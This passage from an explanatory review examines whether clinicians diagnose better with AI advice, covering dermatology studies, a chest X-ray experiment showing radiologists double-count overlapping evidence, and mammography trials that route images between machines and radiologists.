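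The layout of the page affected the accuracy of leading diagnoses about as much as the advice itself did. Half the doctors saw the button for making the suggestion their leading diagnosis at the top of the three options, and half saw it at the bottom. Putting it at the bottom led more doctors to add the suggestion lower down their list, and reduced the accuracy of assisted leading diagnoses by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care doctors.

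Groh and colleagues found that the machine alone was right on 47% of all the images, but they declined to compare this with the doctors' scores. The machine chose from nine labels, while the doctors had to consider any skin disease. The experiment shows augmentation, meaning that doctors did better with the machine's help than without it, but it can't establish whether the combination would also beat the machine on equal terms.

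### Evidence from other studies and from clinics

Krakowski and colleagues combined ten studies of clinicians diagnosing skin cancer with and without a machine's advice. Overall, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. As in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, which was one of the ten, those with the least training gained most:

| | Sensitivity alone | Sensitivity with advice | Specificity alone | Specificity with advice |
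|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Doctors in training | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

With advice, the last group did about as well as unaided dermatologists. People with no medical training may benefit too. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) describes a randomised study of 2,345 Americans in which users of an AI app named skin conditions more accurately than people using an ordinary web search. The app users were only slightly better at deciding what to do next.

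The meta-analysis shows that clinicians were more accurate on average with machine advice than without it. It does not show whether they were more accurate than the machines alone, because Krakowski and colleagues did not pool the machines' accuracy. In most of the studies they reviewed, clinicians saw each case first without advice and then with it, so part of the gain could come from the second look. Darker skin was under-represented in the image collections, so it is unclear whether the average gain applies to patients with darker skin.

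Most of these experiments used images, not patients. Tschandl and colleagues ran one small test closer to practice, in which 11 doctors reconsidered lesions they had earlier examined in person, without being told that the patients had been theirs. With the machine's advice, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions. Their exact diagnoses also improved, from 56% correct to 75%.

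Prospective studies, which collect new cases as patients arrive, remain rare. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) includes 11 such studies from a search up to July 2025. Only one reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with a machine.

In that study, Winkler, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*, had 22 dermatologists examine patients at two centres and rate every suspicious mole. The dermatologists then saw a commercial program's malignancy score and could revise their decisions. This is the form of advice that failed in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, but here it matched the question, which was simply whether the mole was a melanoma. The reported percentages correspond to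 these counts:

| | Melanomas found (of 38) | Benign moles recognised (of 190) | All correct (of 228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 137 | 169 (74.1%) |
| Machine alone | 31 | 169 | 200 (87.7%) |
| Dermatologists with the machine | 38 | 159 | 197 (86.4%) |

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the assisted sensitivity as 91.9% instead of 100%, but only 100% fits the overall accuracy of 86.4%.

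Whether this is complementarity depends on how one weighs missed melanomas against false alarms. The assisted dermatologists were slightly less accurate overall than the machine. However, they found seven melanomas that the machine missed while raising ten more false alarms, and most doctors would accept that exchange because a missed melanoma can be fatal. They also planned to remove 84 benign moles, down from 104 before they saw the scores.

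The machine scored only moles that a dermatologist had already picked out as suspicious, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. Because there were only 38 melanomas, the true sensitivity of the assisted dermatologists could be as low as 91%. Nearly half the moles never had a biopsy and were instead diagnosed by follow-up or expert consensus, so a melanoma that everyone missed could have been counted as benign.

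## Chest X-rays: why good predictions did not help radiologists on average

Doctors usually diagnosed skin lesions better after seeing a machine's probabilities. But in a large experiment on chest X-rays, radiologists did not benefit on average from the same kind of advice, even though the machine was more accurate than most of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, traced this lack of benefit to how the radiologists combined the machine's predictions with their own reading of the image. They first published the study in 2023 and have revised it several times.

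### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The experiment had four conditions: radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the machine's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The machine predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding on a list, without explaining its predictions or marking the image.

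Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the predictions and then again with them. The last two groups let the researchers compare how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the predictions.

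For each finding, radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. Airspace opacity is a cloudy area in the lungs that may be fluid, pus or blood. A cardiomediastinal abnormality affects the heart or the central part of the chest.

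No definitive test exists for most such findings, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai. The specialists read every case with its clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

By this standard, the machine's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined an unaided radiologist's probability with the machine's reached 0.88, so a combination could beat both, but not by much. The machine's rank also depends on whose judgement sets the standard. When the researchers used the average judgement of the other participants instead of the panel's, the machine beat only 43% of the radiologists. Participants may share habits that the machine lacks, which would favour them under that standard.

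### No gain on average

The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, counting "present" as 100% and "absent" as 0%. Their estimates give these average errors, in percentage points:

| | Without clinical history | With clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| Without the machine's predictions | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| With the machine's predictions | 22.9 | 22.1 |

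Clinical history reduced the error by about 4%, which shows that radiologists can use information the machine doesn't have. The machine's predictions made no significant difference to the error, and paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy didn't change this. The predictions also made reading about 4% slower.

When the radiologists saw the machine's predictions, they moved their own probabilities closer to them, shrinking the average gap by about 18%. The machine was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but their average accuracy did not improve.

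### Using a second opinion that overlaps with one's own

Bayes' rule gives the right way to use the machine's prediction, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a finding are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 40% means odds of 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

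log odds after seeing the prediction = log odds from one's own reading + log likelihood ratio of the prediction

The difficulty is choosing which patients to use for the likelihood ratio. The machine's prediction and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same image. To avoid counting its evidence twice, the radiologist has to estimate how common the prediction is among patients whose X-rays he or she finds equally suspicious, rather than among patients in general.

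Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of airspace opacity at 40%. The machine then gives a middling prediction. Among patients with that prediction, 30% have the finding, compared with 15% of patients overall. By itself, the prediction looks like evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (15 ÷ 85), or about 2.4. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence multiplies their initial odds of 0.67 (40 ÷ 60) by 2.4 and gets odds of about 1.6, or a probability of 62%.

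But the machine's prediction already reflects the shadow. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, and 40 of them have the finding. The machine might give a high prediction to most of those 40 and this middling prediction to only 8, while also giving the middling prediction to 24 of the 60 patients without the finding. Of the 32 patients with the middling prediction, 8 have the finding, or 25%. A middling prediction for an X-ray this suspicious is evidence against the finding, so the radiologist should have lowered the 40% estimate instead of raising it.

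### How radiologists weighed the prediction

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

log odds reported = b × log likelihood ratio of the prediction + d × log odds from one's own reading

An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1 and would use the likelihood ratio that allows for overlap. The version that best fitted the radiologists' reports had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, and used the likelihood ratio that ignores overlap. The radiologists therefore gave the machine too little weight relative to their own reading, a mistake called automation neglect, and treated overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect.

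Applied to the example above, the different ways of reading the prediction give these results:

| How the radiologist uses the prediction | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Allows for overlap and gives it full weight | 25% |
| Allows for overlap but gives it a weight of 0.26 | 36% |
| Treats it as independent and gives it full weight | 62% |
| Treats it as independent, with the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88 | 47% |

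Automation neglect can't explain harm by itself. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a reader who makes only this mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so an ideal reader would also have changed every decision that this reader changes. Correlation neglect can send the reader in the wrong direction. In the example, the low weight given to the machine limits the error, because a radiologist who trusted it fully would have gone from 40% to 62%. Urging radiologists to trust a good machine more could therefore make their decisions worse unless they also learn to allow for the overlap between its information and their own.

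The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Models in which radiologists allowed for overlap fitted much worse, even after the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for poor calibration. The same correction made the two weights nearly equal (0.60 and 0.64), so some of the apparent neglect of the machine may come from how radiologists use a probability slider. However, the radiologists in the knee-scan study that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed also made too little use of the machine.

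### When the predictions helped and when they did harm

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the machine gave a finding less than a 20% chance, seeing the prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When the predicted probability was in the middle of the range, seeing it made radiologists' own probabilities less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Very few patients had predictions above 80%, so the effect there is unclear.

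Correlation neglect explains why mid-range predictions did harm. These findings are uncommon, so a prediction of 30% or 40% is above the base rate and looks like evidence for disease. After seeing such predictions, radiologists on average raised their probability estimates, when an ideal reader would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted readings by comparing the change that a radiologist who ignored overlap would make with the change an ideal reader would make:

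| Change made by a reader who ignores overlap | Share of readings | Observed effect of seeing the prediction on error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but larger than it should be | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these effects come to an increase of about 0.2 points, which matches the lack of any average gain.

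The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided answer and then measured improvement from that same answer. A radiologist who was confident and right has little room to improve, so some random variation on a second reading will look like harm. A radiologist whose first answer was unusually poor will tend to do better on the second reading with or without a machine. Sorting by the machine's prediction avoids this problem, since the prediction doesn't change between readings.

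### Giving each case to one party

If seeing the prediction often makes radiologists worse, it may be better not to show it. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a policy that uses the machine's prediction to decide whether each case goes to the machine, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the machine's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding.

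The best policy depends on the cost of missing a finding. For airspace opacity, the machine should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors did better than unaided radiologists and saved about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case.

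The best policy left cases to the machine when it predicted with high confidence that the finding was absent, because it was more accurate on these than radiologists were, even when they saw its prediction. Radiologists handled the cases where the prediction was uncertain. The best policy would have been very different if radiologists had combined the prediction with their own information perfectly. With a miss costing $10,000, radiologists who saw the prediction would have handled 79% of cases, and the machine the rest.

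These results come from a calculation on past cases, whereas mammography trials have used a machine to route real patients. The calculation also treats each finding separately, although one X-ray can show several. Radiologists who know that the machine has removed the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently.

### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the predictions. A hospital could give the predictions only to radiologists like these if it could identify them. Yu and colleagues looked for ways to do so in a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, using 140 of the same radiologists and all 15 findings for which the machine gave a prediction. They found that neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

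Radiologists' accuracy without the machine was also a poor predictor of how much it helped them. Yu and colleagues measured unaided error on one set of cases and the benefit from the machine on another. If they had used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error would have appeared to predict about 0.36 points of extra benefit. Most of that relationship would have been due to chance, because a radiologist who was unlucky on some cases without the machine would seem to improve more with it on those cases.

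The accuracy of each prediction mattered more. Predictions within 20 points of the panel's probability reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points, while the rare predictions that were off by more than 80 points increased them by about 17 points. The radiologists evidently couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and found that calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their average accuracy, may help to predict who benefits. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better-calibrated ones gained more, by about 0.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. One plausible reason is that people who know how often they are wrong are better at judging when to defer. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the less accurate ones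 gained more, by about 0.7 points.

These differences are small and depend on the method. Neither was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists, and the link with calibration also lost significance under another common measure of calibration. Martin found that average accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% when radiologists had the predictions. He counted a probability as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far the probabilities were from the panel's answer on two findings, so Martin's figures can show a small gain where theirs showed none.

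### When a reader can expect to gain

Amin and colleagues worked out how the effects of correlation neglect should change as machines improve. In their model, the physician and the machine each draw on clues, and the overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the physician already has. The benefit of the machine's advice is the value of the new clues minus a penalty for using the advice badly.

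A simplified version of the model, which ignores how common the disease is, shows how this works. Suppose the physician has 40 equally informative clues, and three-quarters of the machine's clues are among them. The physician sees only the machine's overall estimate and weights it by the number of clues behind it, as if they were all new. The table gives the number of separate clues that would produce an equally accurate estimate:

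| Machine's clues | Already known to the physician | Physician alone | Machine alone | Both, ignoring overlap | Both, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 40 | 8 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| 32 | 24 | 40 | 32 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| 52 | 39 | 40 | 52 | 49.8 | 52.1 |

A physician who ignores the overlap does worse with the weakest machine than alone. With the middle machine, the combination does better than either alone, but the strongest machine does better alone than in combination. A physician who allows for the overlap always does better with a machine than either would alone, though the gain is very small when the machine is much weaker or much stronger than the physician.

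Amin and colleagues found that when overlap is low, even a physician who ignores the overlap benefits from a weak machine's advice. When overlap is very high, giving the physician advice is never the best option. The physician alone is best until the machine improves enough that the machine alone is best. They expect the machine alone to eventually be best at any level of overlap if machines improve and people don't learn to use them better. CheXpert is now an old design, so with a current model there might be even less reason to show predictions to a radiologist who double-counts.

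A reader who wants to allow for overlap still has to know how reliable the machine is, and often doesn't. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a cautious reader can be sure of gaining without knowing this. Their reader compares the machine's prediction with what the machine usually predicts when the reader's own estimate is at that level, and then makes a small adjustment:

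final estimate = own estimate + b × (machine's prediction − the prediction one would expect from one's own estimate)

For example, a forecaster might estimate that a product will sell 40,000 copies. When this forecaster says 40,000, the machine usually predicts 50,000, but this time it predicts 30,000. The surprise is −20,000, and with b at 0.2 the final estimate is 36,000. You can learn what the machine usually predicts without knowing how any of the forecasts turned out.

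Byun and Wilder proved that some adjustment of this kind is sure to reduce the average squared error if two conditions hold. The machine's predictions must have at least a known minimum relationship with the truth, and its errors must be unrelated to the reader's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee survives only when:

shared error < minimum relationship between machine and truth × share of the variation in the reader's estimates that is noise

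The first two quantities are covariances, which measure how strongly two things vary together. If the minimum relationship is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the reader's estimates is noise, the shared error must be below 0.2 to guarantee a gain. For an expert whose estimates are only 10% noise, the limit falls to 0.05, so a gain is hardest to guarantee for skilled readers.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on real forecasting questions. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. Radiologists' and machines' errors on chest X-rays are probably correlated too. Agarwal and colleagues found that unaided radiologists gave higher probabilities when the machine did, even among patients with the same correct answer.

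### Separate roles or better training

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that doctors and machines should stop doing the same task side by side. Rajpurkar described radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. The editorial proposes three ways to divide the work:

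- The machine goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first and records detailed findings, which the machine turns into a concise summary with recommendations.
- The machine handles some cases and radiologists handle others, depending on how clear and complex the images are. They still share some cases, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* explains.

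The X-ray experiment directly supports only the last of these, through the simulated routing policy. It didn't test the other two, and both could bring back the original problem. A radiologist who starts from a machine's summary of the patient's history still has to decide how far to trust it, and may not notice what it left out. Rajpurkar also acknowledged that the technology wasn't ready. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he said the real turning point would be a system that could manage the range of tasks a senior medical resident handles.

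Others would rather improve how doctors and machines work together. Agarwal and colleagues note that their results suggest training could help, because radiologists who combined the information correctly would be the best choice for most cases. Healthcare in Europe reports that the 2024 *Nature Medicine* team wanted radiologists to learn to spot inaccurate predictions, and developers to build models that explain their decisions. A commentary on that paper, covered in Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'*, favoured tailoring the assistance to each clinician's experience and background. That would be hard because experience is a poor predictor of who benefits.

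Ordinary training may not be enough for radiologists to benefit from a machine's predictions. The radiologists in the experiment had already watched a video, read about the algorithm's accuracy, looked at 50 examples of its predictions and passed a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools before. But a radiologist can know how accurate a machine is overall without knowing how much its predictions repeat their own judgement. To learn that, they would probably need to make many independent estimates and then see the machine's prediction and the correct answer for each. Explanations of the predictions may not help much either, since they added only a little to dermatologists' accuracy in diagnosing melanoma.

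A different interface could combine the radiologist's prediction with the machine's, which radiologists find hard to do themselves. The radiologist would enter a probability before seeing the machine's, and a formula would merge the two, as in the combination that reached an AUC of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues caution that radiologists might then change what they report to influence the result, a possibility their experiment didn't test.

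Radiologists change how they use a machine over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Either would lower the rejection rate, so telling them apart requires an independent check of who was correct.

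## Mammography: letting the machine decide who reads the image

As the chest X-ray experiment suggested, a hospital may do better to hide the machine's prediction from radiologists and use it only to decide who reads which image. Breast screening suits this routing because nearly every woman who attends is healthy. In the Swedish and German programmes described below, ordinary screening finds cancer in only five or six women in every 1,000. European guidelines still recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray), because a second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. Many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to keep this up.

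### Setting the thresholds

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a form of routing with two thresholds. The machine scores each mammogram for how suspicious it looks. It labels those below the lower threshold "normal" and those above the upper one "suspicious", and a radiologist reads everything in between.

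The thresholds come from past mammograms with a recorded outcome and radiologist's decision. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 such mammograms, 100 are from women with cancer, and a machine scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Working alone, the machine flags any that score above 50 as suspicious.

| Score | Women with cancer | Healthy women | Machine alone | Radiologist alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
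| 0–20 | 2 | 6,000 | 2 missed, no false alarms | 1 missed, 240 false alarms |
| 20–50 | 13 | 3,000 | 13 missed, no false alarms | 3 missed, 250 false alarms |
| 50–90 | 30 | 880 | None missed, 880 false alarms | 6 missed, 150 false alarms |
| 90–100 | 55 | 20 | None missed, 20 false alarms | 5 missed, 10 false alarms |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 15 missed, 900 false alarms | 15 missed, 650 false alarms |

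With thresholds at 20 and 90, the machine decides the cases in the top and bottom rows, and the radiologist reads only the 3,923 images in the middle two. Together they miss 11 cancers and raise 420 false alarms, fewer of each than either alone. Raising the lower threshold to 50 would leave the radiologist only 910 images to read and cut false alarms to 170, but missed cancers would rise to 21.

Leibig and colleagues compared pairs of thresholds by this kind of counting. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a Google system called CoDoC that instead calculates how much a clinic would gain by referring images with a given score, s:

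advantage(s) = λ × [C₁(s) − M₁(s)] + (1 − λ) × [C₀(s) − M₀(s)]

C₁(s) is the share of all cancers that have score s and that the clinician recognises, and M₁(s) is the share that have score s and that the machine recognises. C₀(s) is the share of all healthy women who have score s and whom the clinician clears, and M₀(s) is the same share for the machine. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC refers an image to the clinician whenever the advantage is positive.

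In the example, setting λ to one half gives the same thresholds, 20 and 90. Referring images that score below 20 to the radiologist would find one more of the 100 cancers but raise false alarms for another 2.4% of the 9,900 healthy women, so the machine reads those images. Referring images that score between 20 and 50 would find ten more cancers and raise false alarms for another 2.5% of healthy women, so the radiologist reads those.

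Counts like these are unreliable when there are few cancers, because one or two cases can shift a threshold a long way. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts across neighbouring scores. This made almost no difference on large datasets, but it helped on an American one with only 26 cancers to learn from. Unlike the jointly trained routing systems described earlier, CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, since hospitals usually can't modify a commercial medical program.

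### Results on past mammograms

Leibig and colleagues had about 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. They used six sites to train the network and set the thresholds, looking for the pair that raised a radiologist's sensitivity most without lowering specificity. At the pair they chose, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. These are the results at the other two sites, with two alternative pairs for comparison:

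| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Images correctly cleared without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Machine alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, chosen thresholds (97% and 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, machine clears more and flags less (95% and 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, machine clears less and flags more (99% and 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

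Overall, the machine was less accurate than the average radiologist, but it was more accurate on images it scored very high or very low. Using the chosen thresholds to decide which images to refer to a radiologist therefore worked better than relying on either alone, an example of complementarity.

This was a simulation, though, and the human baseline was a single radiologist. The study could not have shown an improvement over two radiologists, because it included only cancers that screening had found. Double reading therefore had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, much as the full crowd of volunteers was always right in CrowdSynth's test, and the machine got no credit for spotting cancers that both radiologists had missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all the machine's confident answers. Vara, which makes the system, paid for the study.

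Dvijotham and colleagues used a better reference standard for their British test. They counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months of the mammogram, including cancers that both readers had missed. This is why all the sensitivities are so much lower than in Germany:

| 25,856 British women | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
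| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with the first radiologist, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When the researchers set CoDoC to favor sensitivity, it found more cancers than the radiologists but also raised more false alarms. The researchers counted specificity as no worse if it fell by less than 5 percentage points. That margin is wide for screening, where each point lost means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women.

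The last row, also from a simulation on old images, is stronger evidence. CoDoC with double reading beat both the machine alone and double reading alone on both measures, and the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The study's summary reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the reduction calculated from the specificities is about 20%.

CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it on chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, to decide who needed a laboratory test. They paired radiologists with each of five commercial programs. CoDoC cut false alarms by 5–15% with no significant loss of sensitivity for three of the programs, but gave no reliable improvement for the two most accurate.

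To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases and refer up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the two best programs. The radiologists may have been right on many individual X-rays that these programs got wrong, but a rule that uses only the score can't pick out those X-rays unless radiologists are more accurate than the program across a whole range of scores. The oracle ceiling can therefore be much higher than score-based referral can reach.

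Thresholds can also stop working when the images or patients change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where its results were not used in patients' care. The scores differed enough from those in the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A clinic that skipped this step could clear or flag far more women than it intended.

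### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a more cautious kind of routing on real patients. The machine's score determined only whether one radiologist or two would read the image, and the machine never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* describes the method. A commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale its makers had set so that about a tenth of mammograms would fall at each level.

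| Score | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% or so | Two | The same, with a flag for extra-high risk |

Radiologists first read the image without the marks and then turned them on. They were instructed to recall every woman with the extra-high-risk flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. MASAI therefore combined routing with advice. The researchers wanted radiologists to know the score because they expected this to reduce false alarms on low-scoring images and missed cancers on high-scoring ones.

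Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the screening results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added data on interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due.

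| | With the machine | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The 44% refers to the number of readings, not hours of work, and it isn't clear from the trial reports whether each reading took longer.

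Interval cancers were 12% less common with the machine, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, which found 76 more with the machine than without it. The rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undetected at the end of follow-up. Some of those would have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ,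 meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Detection of the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

MASAI compared its screening process only with reading by two radiologists, and no group of women had their mammograms read by the machine alone. It therefore shows that the process is better, but it can't show that radiologists and the machine together beat either alone.

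To work alone without overwhelming clinics, the machine would have needed a much higher cut-off than a score of 10. About 7.2% of women in the machine group scored 10, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the group. They recalled 38.9% of the women flagged as extra-high risk, despite the instruction. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. Recalling everyone who scored 10 would have caught most cancers but sent more than three times as many women for further tests.

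The trial also tested routing and advice together. Having one radiologist instead of two read most images saves labour, but it can hardly have helped find more cancers. Radiologists more likely found the extra cancers because they saw the machine's scores and marks.

Advice on mammograms doesn't always have this effect. AuntMinnie reports that a March 2026 study led by Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when radiologists in the United States used an approved AI tool. One radiologist normally reads each mammogram there.

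### A German study in which radiologists chose when to use AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a much larger study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites and used a later version of Leibig and colleagues' system. Two radiologists still read every image. The software tagged images that scored below the lower threshold as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist called an image normal when its score was above the upper threshold, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

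Radiologists chose for each image whether to use the viewer with AI or their ordinary one, and the AI group consisted of all women for whom at least one of the two readers had used AI. Some radiologists read the images tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, where they could get through them quickly, and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, which had better zoom tools and made it easier to discuss difficult images with colleagues. As a result, the AI group had more than its share of women who were very unlikely to have cancer.

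The published counts show how this distorts the comparison:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Images tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 images tagged "normal" | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 other images | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 images overall | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The AI group's detection rate was 25% higher among images without the tag, but only about 8% higher overall, because the AI group had fewer untagged images.

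Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated the chance that each image's readers would use AI, based on who the readers were and whether the image was tagged "normal", and gave the most weight to images where this chance was close to 50%. After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

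The adjustment also reversed the result for recalls. Radiologists recalled more women in the AI group before the adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) but slightly fewer after it (37.4 against 38.3). The conclusion that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment being right.

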